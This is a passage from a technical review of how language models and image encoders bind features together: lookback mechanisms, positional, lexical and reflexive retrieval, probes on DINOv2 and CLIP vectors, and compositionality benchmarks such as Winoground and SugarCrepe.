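Prakash and colleagues found a pattern they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of the same information. One copy, the address, is at an earlier token, together with the payload, which is the information to be fetched. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. Attention at the later token matches the pointer with the address and brings the payload forward. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this because the question comes after the story. With an address stored beside each fact, the model doesn't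 have to prepare for every possible question.

Answering takes two lookbacks in a row:

1. At each drink, the model has stored the ordering IDs of the character and the container, along with the drink's own ordering ID. The question supplies pointers to a character and a container, and the "binding lookback" fetches the matching drink's ordering ID.
2. The "answer lookback" uses that ordering ID as a pointer and fetches the word for the drink.

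To test this, they used a story in which the first drink was beer and the second was coffee, and the right answer was coffee. A second story had the characters and containers in reverse order and different drinks, and its right answer was tea, the first drink. They copied the activations at the last token of the second story into the model's run on the first story. Copying them at layer 56 or later made the model answer "tea", so the word had already reached the last token by then. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activations at those layers must have encoded the drink's position in the list, but not the drink itself.

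Lookbacks may also help models keep track of changes. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, used texts in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and someone then swaps the contents. The four Gemma and Llama models appear to keep the original pairings and apply the swap when a question comes, rather than rewrite both pairings as soon as they read about the swap. When asked about Box R, they switch to the pointer for Box S and fetch the sock from where the text first mentioned it.

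In Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to reach an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the whole model and 0.34 for random sets of heads. One group of these heads determines which position in the text the model attends to. Oh and Demberg copied only this group's attention patterns from a text that listed the two boxes in the opposite order. The heads then attended to the rabbit's position, and the model's score for the rabbit rose by 6.79. In a control, the patterns came from a text that differed only in its objects, and the score for that text's object rose by 0.26.

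### Three ways to find the same answer

Most of the evidence for retrieval by order came from lists of two or three pairs, and order predicted answers less well with seven. Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger tested lists of up to 20 groups in *Mixing Mechanisms*. A group is a set of two or three words that belong together, such as a person and a drink. They proposed that models combine three mechanisms, which can be illustrated with the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and the question of what Tim loves:

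- **Positional:** the model works out that the question is about the fourth group and fetches the answer from the fourth group.
- **Lexical:** the model keeps the word "Tim" and fetches the answer from the group that contains Tim.
- **Reflexive:** the model obtains a pointer to the word "tea" itself, then follows the pointer to that word.

All three give "tea", so the model's answer can't show which one it used. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They copied the activations at the last token into the run on the first text, at the last layer before the model fetches the answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer:

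| Mechanism | What the copied activations specify | Answer from the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | The group containing Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |

If the copied activations had no effect, the model would still answer "tea".

The reflexive mechanism is useful because attention in a language model lets a token take in information only from earlier tokens. The lexical mechanism works for "What does Tim love?" because "tea" comes after "Tim", so the model can copy "Tim" to the position of "tea" and use it as an address there. For "Who loves tea?", the answer "Tim" comes before "tea", so the activations at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. The model can instead copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to the position of "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model gets the pointer from the earlier "tea" and follows it back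 to "Tim".

In the table, the reflexive prediction is also the right answer to the second question, so the copied activations might have contained the word "pie" rather than a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was a word missing from the first text, such as "cod". If the activations had already contained the word, the model would have answered "cod", but it did not. It did answer "cod" when they copied the activations from one layer later.

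They also blocked attention in Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, using texts about objects in boxes. When the answer came first in its group, they stopped the box's letter in the question from attending to the same letter in the list and the token after it. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came last, they stopped the question's key word from attending to any of the listed items in every layer, and accuracy was still 90%. This fits the account, because the lexical mechanism needs only the word in the question, while the reflexive mechanism must get a pointer from the list.

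### What happens with twenty groups

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and ran two of the models on all ten of their tasks. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when the copied activations pointed to the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the smallest Gemma model, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the others. Most of the answers that matched none of the three mechanisms came from groups near the one that the positional mechanism specified, so the model had located the position only approximately.

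The answer's position within its group determines which other mechanism is stronger. The reflexive mechanism is stronger if the answer comes first, and the lexical mechanism is stronger if it comes last. If the answer is in the middle of a group of three, the model uses both.

To check whether these mechanisms were enough to explain the model's behaviour, they built a formula that gives each group i a score:

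score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms specify (2, 1 and 3 in the example with Ann). N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ(p) that depends on the place in the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each add to the score of exactly one group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the weights and the width to the small Gemma model's answers on a task about musicians, then compared the formula's predictions with the model's probabilities on held-out cases. A similarity of 1 means the two distributions are identical. The ranges cover answers in the first, second and third places of a group.

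| Prediction based on | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.94–0.96 |
| All three, with an exact place instead of a bell curve | 0.85–0.86 |
| Positional only, with a bell curve | 0.69–0.84 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67–0.68 |
| Positional only, with an exact place | 0.42–0.46 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44–0.57 |

The 95% agreement that the paper reports is the full formula's average score. It measures how similar the formula's probabilities are to the model's, not how often the formula picks the right answer. The low score for an exact place also makes retrieval by order look worse than it is, because that version gives every other group a probability of zero. Allowing for blur raises the score to between 0.69 and 0.84 without the other mechanisms, so the older account was wrong mainly about how precise the order is.

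The 20% figure comes from an experiment designed to make the mechanisms point to different groups. In ordinary text they all point to the same group, so the figure doesn't mean that models usually get the middle of a list wrong. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism and one of the others point to the same group, the model consistently gave the answer from that group.

The blur depends more on the number of groups than on the length of the text. Adding filler to shorter lists to make them as long as the 20-group texts changed the results only slightly. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

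Zhou found that in lists of up to eight facts, the average activations for questions about neighbouring facts were closer together later in the list, which probably explains the blur. Zhou also steered models to a different fact by adding the average difference in activations between questions about two list positions, measured on other lists. Steering worked better for facts whose average activation was farther from the nearest other average. It worked best for the first fact and usually only slightly better for the last fact than for the middle ones, so the last fact had less of an advantage than in the patching experiments. With four facts, steering produced the intended answer in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5 but only 54% in Gemma 3 and 36% in Llama 3.1.

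The number of pairs a model can handle varies even more. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured how long a list had to be before a model's accuracy fell below halfway between chance and its accuracy on a single pair. The median was 3 pairs for 17 models with training methods from before 2023 and 16 pairs for 12 newer ones. Size alone didn't help the Pythia models, which stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

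### The design of the model changes the mixture

All nine models in *Mixing Mechanisms* use rotary position embeddings in every layer. Many newer models encode token positions differently in different layers, and some omit them from certain layers. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching experiments on 22 models. In all 13 models that use rotary embeddings in every layer, the positional mechanism explained more answers than either of the others. In all nine models whose position encoding varies by layer, the lexical or the reflexive mechanism explained the most. Of the answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism's share ranged from 65% in the largest Qwen2.5 model to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

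These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models with the same number of parameters and the same training settings. The first had the standard design. In the second, half the layers could attend only to nearby tokens. The third was like the second but had no position embeddings in the layers that could attend to the whole text. The positional mechanism explained 18%, 19% and 10% of their answers, respectively. A linear probe could read an item's place in the list with 95% accuracy in the first model, 92% in the second and 83% in the third, but it could read which object the item was paired with about 99% of the time in all three. Token positions therefore seem to help a model work out the order of a list, though it can ignore them afterward.

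The change improves some kinds of retrieval and worsens others. In one test, the small models had to find the value for one of four keys, each made of four words. When the keys had no words in common, the standard model's accuracy was 97% and the third model's was 88%. When the keys shared two words, accuracy fell to 85% and 57%. But when the task was to return all the values stored under one key, the standard model scored 35% and the third model 81%. Retrieval by content seems to be better at finding everything relevant than at choosing between similar items.

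### How this changes the binding ID account

Binding IDs now look more like positions on a scale than separate labels. Feng and Steinhardt had already found that LLaMA confused pairs whose binding IDs were close together. Neighbouring groups in a long list have similar IDs, which would explain why so many wrong answers come from nearby groups.

The lexical mechanism is a bigger change to the original account. If the model uses the word "Alice" as an address, the activations at "France" must contain information about Alice that affects the answer, which the original account ruled out. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with texts such as "The pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q". They replaced the activations at both box letters with activations from a text in which the pen and the ball were swapped. The letters and their order were the same, so under the original account the answers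 should not have changed. In the small Gemma model, the answers often changed, at rates close to those for the lexical mechanism in the main experiment.

Feng and Steinhardt probably missed this because they mostly used two pairs. In a list of two, each pair is at an end, where the positional mechanism is strong enough to determine the answer without the lexical one.

Even so, the model could represent France the same way whoever lives there. It might add information about Alice alongside the vector for France, as it does with a tag, without changing that vector. The patching experiments copy all the activations at a position together, so they can't distinguish this from a representation of France that changes with the person.

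## Do image encoders record which features belong to the same object?

Image encoders record which features belong to the same object, but mostly in their spatial tokens, which are vectors for individual patches of the picture. Most encoders also produce a summary token, a single vector for the whole picture. Systems that match pictures with captions use the summary token, while vision-language models usually receive the spatial tokens.

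Most of the experiments use two families of encoder, DINOv2 and CLIP. Meta trained DINOv2 on images alone, to give consistent outputs for different crops of the same image. OpenAI trained CLIP to give matching images and captions similar vectors.

### Measuring binding information

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, describe each picture with two lists of zeros and ones. The feature code F has an entry for each feature, which is 1 if the feature appears anywhere in the picture. The object code O has an entry for each possible object, which is 1 if that object is present. With two colours and two shapes, the codes look like this:

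| Picture | F: red, blue, square, circle | O: red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Blue square and red circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Red square and red circle | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

Knowing O is always enough to work out F, but the first two pictures have the same F and different O.

Binding information is the amount that a representation Z reduces uncertainty about O:

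I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty before looking at Z, in bits, and H(O|Z) is the uncertainty that remains after. Suppose every picture contains two of the four objects, and all six pairs are equally likely. Then H(O) is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A representation that records only which features are present identifies the objects in four of the six pairs. It can't distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a red circle and a blue square. Its binding information is still 2.25 bits, 87% of the maximum, even though it doesn't record how the features are paired.

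Huang and colleagues therefore also measure the information about objects beyond what the features reveal:

I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z)

The subtraction works because O determines F. For the representation that records only features, both terms on the right are 2.25 bits, so their difference is zero out of a possible 0.33 bits.

Huang and colleagues estimate H(O|Z) by training probes to predict the entries of O from Z and adding up the probes' losses in bits. The expected loss can't be lower than the true uncertainty, so using a weak probe underestimates I(O;Z). A picture's pixels already determine which objects it shows, and Huang and colleagues prove that later layers can't add binding information, so a perfect probe would find all of it in the pixels. The useful question is how much a fairly simple probe can recover from the encoder's output.

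### The summary token and the spatial tokens

The main experiment used DINOv2-Large and pictures of coloured shapes, drawn from eight colours and eight shapes. Each picture contained 18 different objects, which used six of the colours and six of the shapes and were scattered without overlap. Each choice of six colours and six shapes allows about eight billion sets of objects. Knowing which colours and shapes are present therefore leaves 32.9 of the 39.9 bits of uncertainty about which objects are in the picture. The test pictures used selections of colours and shapes that were not in the training pictures.

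| Probe | Input | Binding information recovered | Recovered beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary token | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | Summary token | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Deep network | Summary token | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Attention | Spatial tokens | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The linear probe recovered 5.7 bits, of which the features account for 5.4, so it found almost nothing about pairing. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply pairs of entries in the vector, recovered much more. The deep network had about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe but recovered only 1.5 bits more. Most of the recoverable binding information therefore seems to be in products of two entries. A better probe might find more, so the summary token could contain more than 48.5%.

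The attention probe gives each spatial token a weight, takes the weighted average of the tokens and applies a quadratic readout to the result. When the target object was in the picture, the largest weight was almost always on that object's patch. This makes the task much easier, because the token at a red square, for example, contains little information about distant objects. The spatial tokens therefore work like the spatial slots described in Greff and colleagues' survey.

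### Does the summary token reuse colours and shapes?

The quadratic probe also gives some evidence about how the summary token represents pairs. For each object, it multiplies the summary vector z by two matrices, U and V, and scores the object by the dot product of the results. In the free version, each of the 64 objects has its own U and V. Huang and colleagues also trained a version with one U for each colour and one V for each shape, so that

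score(red square) = (U_red z) · (V_square z) + b,

where b is a constant. The probes for red squares and red circles then have to share U_red. This version had a sixth of the parameters and recovered 15.5 bits, compared with 17.9 for the free version.

The shared version couldn't work if U_red z were a single number for the amount of red in the picture, because multiplying the amount of red by the amount of square gives the same result when the colours are swapped. But U_red z is a list of numbers, so it can also contain information about which objects are red, such as their positions.

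For example, suppose the encoder gives a red square the tag t₁ and a blue circle the tag t₂, and stores each property by multiplying the object's tag by a matrix for that property. A probe could then learn a U_red that recovers the tags of all red objects and a V_square that recovers the tags of all squares. Here, U_red and V_square would both give t₁, and V_circle would give t₂. If the tags have length one and are at right angles, the score before adding b is t₁ · t₁ = 1 for a red square and t₁ · t₂ = 0 for a red circle. The probe can use the same U_red for every shape without losing accuracy.

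The shared probe could also read a purely conjunctive code, which has a separate direction for each of the 64 objects. U_red would select all the red objects and V_square all the squares, and the dot product would keep only the red square. A linear probe could read such a code too, but the linear probe recovered almost nothing beyond features. Together, the two results suggest that the summary token combines reusable parts for colours and shapes in some multiplicative way.

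The probes were trained on all 64 combinations, though, so their results don't show how the encoders represent new ones. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) tried to predict the summary vectors of two-object scenes from learned vectors for each colour and shape, including products of those vectors. They tested the predictions on scenes containing only held-out combinations. For both CLIP and DINOv2, the predicted vectors contained the right colours and shapes, but probes could identify almost none of the objects. The parts that the shared probe found are therefore not enough to predict how these encoders represent a new combination, at least with this form of product.

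Linear probes do much better when there are only two objects. Uselis and colleagues found that the summary vector of a two-object scene is close to a sum of two object vectors, which explained 75% to 88% of the variation across their image tests. A linear probe identified the objects with 96% accuracy on CLIP and 71% on an encoder with random weights, so training is responsible for only part of CLIP's accuracy. When they subtracted the estimated parts for individual colours and shapes from CLIP's vectors, accuracy was still 85%, but subtracting the whole object vectors reduced it to 1%. The object vectors must therefore contain interaction terms that a linear probe can read. These terms are probably much harder to separate with 18 objects.

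Comparing summary vectors directly reveals even less. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, used cosine similarity to try to match each picture to one with the same shapes in the same positions but different colours. Accuracy was about 13% for the CLIP models, 20% to 30% for the DINOv2 models and 45% for the best of 26 encoders.

### Hidden objects and photographs

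Binding gets harder when objects hide parts of each other. Huang and colleagues tested this on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of solid objects, by lowering the camera in steps so that objects in front covered more of those behind. DINOv2-Large's binding information beyond features fell from 58.7% with the highest camera to 45.0% with the lowest. These tests used the summary token joined to the average of the spatial tokens as input, so the results can't be compared directly with those for either one alone.

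The method gave similar results on photographs from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled the objects and their attributes. Huang and colleagues used the 20 most common kinds of object, paired with either 20 colours or 20 common attributes:

| Encoder | Coloured shapes | CLEVR | Photographs: colours | Photographs: attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 41.8% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 47.0% |
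| CLIP, 224-pixel input | 47.7% | 68.1% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
| CLIP, 336-pixel input | 56.4% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

The coloured-shape dataset here used seven colours and seven shapes. CLIP did better with larger input pictures on every dataset, which suggests that some binding errors come from a lack of visual detail. The figures for photographs are less certain because nobody controls which objects appear together in them. Huang and colleagues therefore had to estimate the total uncertainty by assuming that objects occur independently, but a photograph with a bus in it is more likely to contain a road than one without.

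### Finding one object in a crowd

In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) tested how much a probe's results depend on the way it combines the spatial tokens. They used SigLIP, a contrastive model similar to CLIP, and left it unchanged. Each picture contained one target, a circle or upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, among 10 to 50 other objects. Some of the others shared the target's colour and some shared its shape, but none combined a target colour with a target shape. The task was to name the target's colour and shape.

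A foveated probe takes a weighted average of the spatial tokens, with each token's weight based on its dot product with a query vector. This lets the probe focus on one part of the image, and it is named after the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. The probe is trained without the target's location.

For the test, Michalkiewicz and colleagues edited copies of the pictures, swapping the target's colour, shape or both with those of other objects. The swaps didn't change how many objects had each colour or shape. A probe got credit only if it was right about both the original and the copy. A probe that relies only on these counts gives the same answer for both pictures, so it can't get both right.

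Another test used photographs of two objects of the same kind but different colours, with questions such as "What color is the above animal?" In this test, the probe's query came from the question, and both questions about a photograph had to be answered correctly.

| What the classifier received | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | – | 2.3% |
| Summary vector | 3.2% | 3.8% |
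| Plain average of spatial tokens | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Foveated average | 93.5% | 17.0% |
| Average over the target's true location | 99.3% | 33.0% |
| Random guessing | 2.8% | 1.0% |

When the target was alone in the picture, accuracy was at least 99.6% with every method. The plain average dilutes the target. If an edit changes M of the N tokens, the average moves by M/N times their mean change. SigLIP has 729 spatial tokens, so changing six of them moves the average by less than 1% of their mean change, while all the other objects still contribute to it. On the paper's measure, variation in the other objects had 7 to 15 times as much effect on the plain average as a change to the target, and about 0.3 times as much on the foveated average.

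The foveated probe could add to a token's score for having a target colour and again for having a target shape, and only the target would get both additions. A code in which colour and shape add up at each location would therefore be enough, without a special element for red circles.

The summary vector may still contain binding information despite its low scores. The classifier was a small network trained on 6,000 pictures, whereas Huang and colleagues used larger probes and 39,200 training pictures. On the photographs, even a classifier that received the target's true location got only a third of the pairs right, which Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute largely to unreliable colour labels and objects with several colours. CLIP and SigLIP 2 showed the same pattern on both tasks.

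### Which patches belong to the same object?

A small shape may fit in one patch, but a person or a car covers many. To bind the features of a large object, an encoder also has to represent which patches belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide whether two patches of a photograph belong to the same object. On DINOv2-Large, the best probe was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different".

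The probe scores two patch vectors x and y with xᵀWy, the same form that Feng and colleagues used to match tags in language models. A linear probe did much worse. It adds up a separate score for each patch, and such a sum can't show whether the patches match.

Accuracy also depended on how the encoder was trained. It was 84.2% for an encoder trained to classify pictures, 82.9% for CLIP and 76.3% for MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

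In a picture with two identical red cars, the probe distinguished the cars best in the middle layers of DINOv2-Large. In later layers it increasingly treated them as one object. Two identical patches differ only in their position, and Li and colleagues found that position also became harder to read in the late layers. They suggest that the encoder uses position to separate objects and then discards it.

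The accuracy figure hides how much the signal depends on distance. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, looked only at pairs of patches from the same object and measured how often the probe joined them. For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on the COCO collection of photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. It closely followed the curve

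P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c,

where d is the distance in patches. The first term shrinks to 37% of its size every λ patches, and c is the level that remains at long distances. Singal estimated λ at about 5.5 and c at about 0.43. CLIP gave a similar curve. The exact value of λ depended on the probe, but the probability fell with distance for all three types of probe that Singal tried.

Some of this is expected, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. Singal puts more weight on the finding that the signal partly tracks the object's class. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to separate two different objects if they belonged to the same class, such as two chairs. This gap stayed about the same when Singal matched the pairs for distance or object size, and it was about twice as large as the gap for a simple measure of similarity between patches. The signal therefore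 reflects both whether patches are nearby and connected and whether they show the same kind of thing, so high accuracy on ordinary photographs overstates how well it identifies individual objects.

Singal found that occlusion made no difference once object size was controlled. This seems to contradict the CLEVR result, but the two experiments measure different things. The same-object probe compares patches that are both visible, while Huang and colleagues' probes have to identify the colour and shape of an object that may be mostly hidden.

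Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, designed a test that can't be solved using distance or class. All the patch pairs came from objects of the same category, and each distance and direction had equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. Without training a probe, they compared the patches in several ways using the encoder's own vectors and attention, and measured how often a same-object pair scored higher than a different-object pair. Guessing would give 0.5.

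Across eight encoders, similarity between the patch vectors scored only 0.55 to 0.63, while the best comparisons based on attention scored 0.62 to 0.81. MAE had one of the highest scores, although the trained probes in earlier studies had detected little in it. That weak result may therefore be due more to the probes than to a failure by MAE to separate objects.

Sabri and colleagues then averaged the positions that each patch attended to in one DINOv2 attention head and called the result the patch's "attention address". Patches on the same object tended to have similar addresses even when they looked different. In deciding whether two body parts, such as a head and a torso, belonged to the same person, comparing addresses scored 0.935 and comparing patch vectors scored 0.651. Identical copies of a zebra had separate addresses, and when one copy moved, its address moved with it. The zebra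 addresses came from layer 10 of 12, so identical objects can remain distinct in late layers even if Li and colleagues' probe no longer separates them.

### Does the encoder use this information?

Most of these results show only that the binding information is decodable. Huang and colleagues note that their probes may find information that the model can't access. Some experiments have changed the activations of image encoders, but none has done the equivalent of Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of binding IDs.

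Li and colleagues shuffled the part of each patch vector that their probe relied on among the patches of a picture, in layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They then retrained a simple classifier to mark the outline of each object. Its score fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the encoder also did worse on its original training task. When they instead replaced that part of each patch vector with its average over the patch's object, the score rose to 37.0%. This suggests that the signal is useful for separating objects. But the shuffled part may contain other information, and Li and colleagues say that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance.

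Other experiments show that some of the signal comes from continuous outlines. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) used pictures of two identical blobs, so that colour and texture couldn't separate them. Same-object probes worked better on whole blobs than on blobs whose outlines were broken up by rotating or rearranging patches. Some attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, responded strongly when an outline continued from one patch to the next. Replacing the outputs of the five most responsive heads with their averages often reduced the probe's accuracy more for whole blobs than for broken ones. The probe was still well above chance on the broken blobs, so continuous outlines are only one of the cues.

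Sabri and colleagues found that part of a patch's query, the vector that determines where it attends, specifies a region of the picture. In 215 photographs, they took a patch on one person and replaced this part of its query in one attention head with the corresponding part from a patch on another person. The patch's attention in that head moved towards the other person, while random changes of the same size had little effect. But in later layers, the heads that distinguish individuals still attended more to the original person, so the edit did not change which person the rest of the network associated with the patch.

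## Why do image–text matching models miss swapped attributes?

Image–text matching models miss swapped attributes because their image and text vectors encode which attribute belongs to which object in different ways, and training does little to align the two. Given a picture of a blue cylinder and a red cube, CLIP scores the correct caption higher than "red cylinder and blue cube" only slightly more often than chance. Yet a linear probe can recover the cube's colour from either CLIP's image vector or its caption vector with over 95% accuracy.

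### How a caption gets its score

A contrastive model has two encoders that work separately. One turns the picture into a summary vector v, and the other turns the caption into a summary vector t. With both scaled to length one, the caption's score is the dot product v · t, also called the cosine similarity. In training, the model receives a batch of captioned pictures and learns to score the true pairs higher than the other combinations.

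The model chooses between a caption t and its swapped version t′ by the sign of v · (t − t′), so whatever the two captions have in common cancels out. Researchers say a model behaves like a "bag of words" if it scores the captions as though each were an unordered list of words. This can happen because the text encoder gives both captions the same vector, or because the vectors differ in a direction unrelated to how the image encoder represents which attribute belongs to which object.

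Training rarely penalises this behaviour. Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, note that training captions are usually long and detailed, so a list of their words is enough to find the right picture in a batch. A short phrase such as "a red couch" is harder to match this way, because many pictures contain a couch and something red. When they trained SigLIP further with such phrases as extra captions, its accuracy on captions with swapped attributes rose from 71.5% to 78.8%, compared with 74.2% after further training on the same pictures without the phrases.

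### The caption-swap tests

In 2022, Thrush and colleagues introduced Winoground, a test in which each item has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in different orders. A model passes an item only if it scores the right caption higher for each picture and the right picture higher for each caption. Random scores would pass one item in six. People passed 85.5% of the items, while the models of the time performed near or below chance. Some of these failures may not be binding failures. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that a model can also fail because it can't find a small or out-of-focus object.

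In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2023), Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced ARO, a benchmark that tests relations, attributes and word order. They argued that a model can do well at ordinary image search without using any of these. They also trained a version of CLIP, called NegCLIP, with shuffled captions as additional wrong answers.

Shuffling a caption's words often produces nonsense, such as "a dirt with a small road on a red moped". In *SugarCrepe* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues showed that a text-only model could pass many of the earlier tests just by choosing the more plausible caption. They replaced the wrong captions with ones that were still wrong but fluent and sensible.

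Models can still learn to do well on SugarCrepe for the wrong reasons. A later version, SugarCrepe++, adds a second correct caption in different words and requires both to score higher than the wrong one. Pham and colleagues tested CE-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on altered captions. It scored 74.9% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, compared with 63% for the original CLIP. On SugarCrepe++, CE-CLIP scored 34.3%, close to the 33% expected from guessing and below the original's 44% to 46%.

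Two other recent studies used tests in Winoground's format. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, reported results on Winoground itself and on ColorSwap, which concentrates on colours. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, made a test called BiSCoR-Ctrl from CLEVR scenes. For its colour items, they rendered each scene again with the colours of two objects exchanged and everything else unchanged. The table gives the percentage correct for small versions of three contrastive models:

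| Test | Guessing | CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, swapped captions | 50 | 62.5 | 65.8 | 71.9 |
| SugarCrepe++, swapped captions | 33 | 43.8 | 48.0 | 57.9 |
| Winoground | 17 | 7.3 | 10.3 | – |
| ColorSwap | 17 | 12.0 | 30.3 | – |
| BiSCoR-Ctrl, colours | 17 | 1.5 | – | 3.7 |

Newer models are better, but size doesn't solve the problem. The giant version of SigLIP 2 scored only 6.0% on the colour part of BiSCoR-Ctrl. For comparison, GPT-4.1, a vision-language model from 2025, scored 69.8% on Winoground and 91.1% on ColorSwap.

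Scores below the guessing rate don't mean that the models consistently choose the wrong pairing. If one caption scores slightly higher than the other with both pictures, the model fails the item, and this is likely when the two pictures have almost the same vector. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose a more lenient measure, which only asks whether the correct matches have a higher total score than the swapped ones:

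v₁ · t₁ + v₂ · t₂ > v₁ · t₂ + v₂ · t₁

This is the same as (v₁ − v₂) · (t₁ − t₂) > 0, which tests whether the change in the caption's vector points roughly the same way as the change in the picture's vector. A general preference for one caption cancels out. Guessing now gives 50%. CLIP scored 60% on Winoground and 78% on ColorSwap, and SigLIP scored 67% and 88%. So the two encoders represent pairings in partly matching ways, at least for colours. However, the measure relies on knowing that each caption fits exactly one of the two pictures, and a search engine given a single caption doesn't have that information.

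### What each vector records by itself

All these tests compare a picture with a caption, so they can't show whether the pairing is missing from one of the vectors or present in both but mismatched. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested the vectors separately, using three sets of computer-generated pictures with two objects each:

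- **CLEVR:** cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours.
- **PUG:SPAR:** 32 kinds of animal with four colours or textures. The animal on the left is always blue or grass-textured and the one on the right is always red or stone-textured, so a probe could use position as a shortcut.
- **PUG:SPARE:** a new set, made to remove this shortcut, in which 12 kinds of animal appear in eight colours on either side.

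For each kind of object, they trained one linear probe to name its attribute from the image vector and another to name it from the vector for a caption. The test scenes had combinations of two coloured objects that were not in the training scenes, but each coloured object had appeared in training with other partners. The table shows test accuracy, together with CLIP's accuracy in choosing between the correct and the swapped caption:

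| Pictures | Probe on image vector | Probe on text vector | CLIP's choice of caption | Choice after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Random guessing would give the probes an accuracy of 0.12 (0.25 on PUG:SPAR), but that baseline is too low for testing binding. A probe that could detect which two colours were in a CLEVR scene, but not which object had which, would score about 0.56, because both objects have the same colour in one scene in eight and it would pick the right colour half the time in the rest.

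For an empirical comparison, Koishigarina and colleagues also trained CLIP's encoders from random weights to report only which colours were present. Probes on these artificial bag-of-words encoders scored 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. Both scores are above 0.56, so the encoders still contained some information about pairing, even though their training didn't require it. This makes the comparison weaker for text, where CLIP's 1.00 is only 0.15 higher, than for images, where the difference is 0.30.

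The pairing also has little effect on the cosine similarity between text vectors. SugarCrepe++ includes a test of the text encoder alone, in which two captions with the same meaning must be more similar to each other than to a swapped caption. Pham and colleagues found that one CLIP model passed 23.9% of these items and SigLIP 2 passed 42.0%. A probe can isolate the part of the vector that records the pairing, but cosine similarity depends on the whole vector, including the parts that reflect which words the captions share.

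CLIP's image vectors become harder to read as the number of objects grows. When Koishigarina and colleagues increased the number of objects in CLEVR scenes from two to ten, accuracy fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 for images but stayed above 0.8 for text.

They also tried a search task in which a linear classifier had to detect a single red sphere among many green spheres and red cubes. Its accuracy was above 0.80 with up to 35 objects, while CLIP itself did no better than guessing when choosing between two captions. The classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence of binding than it seems, because a vector that recorded only the amounts of each colour and shape would be enough for this task. Without the red sphere, there are as many red objects as cubes, and with it there is one more red object than cubes.

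### Correcting the match with one matrix

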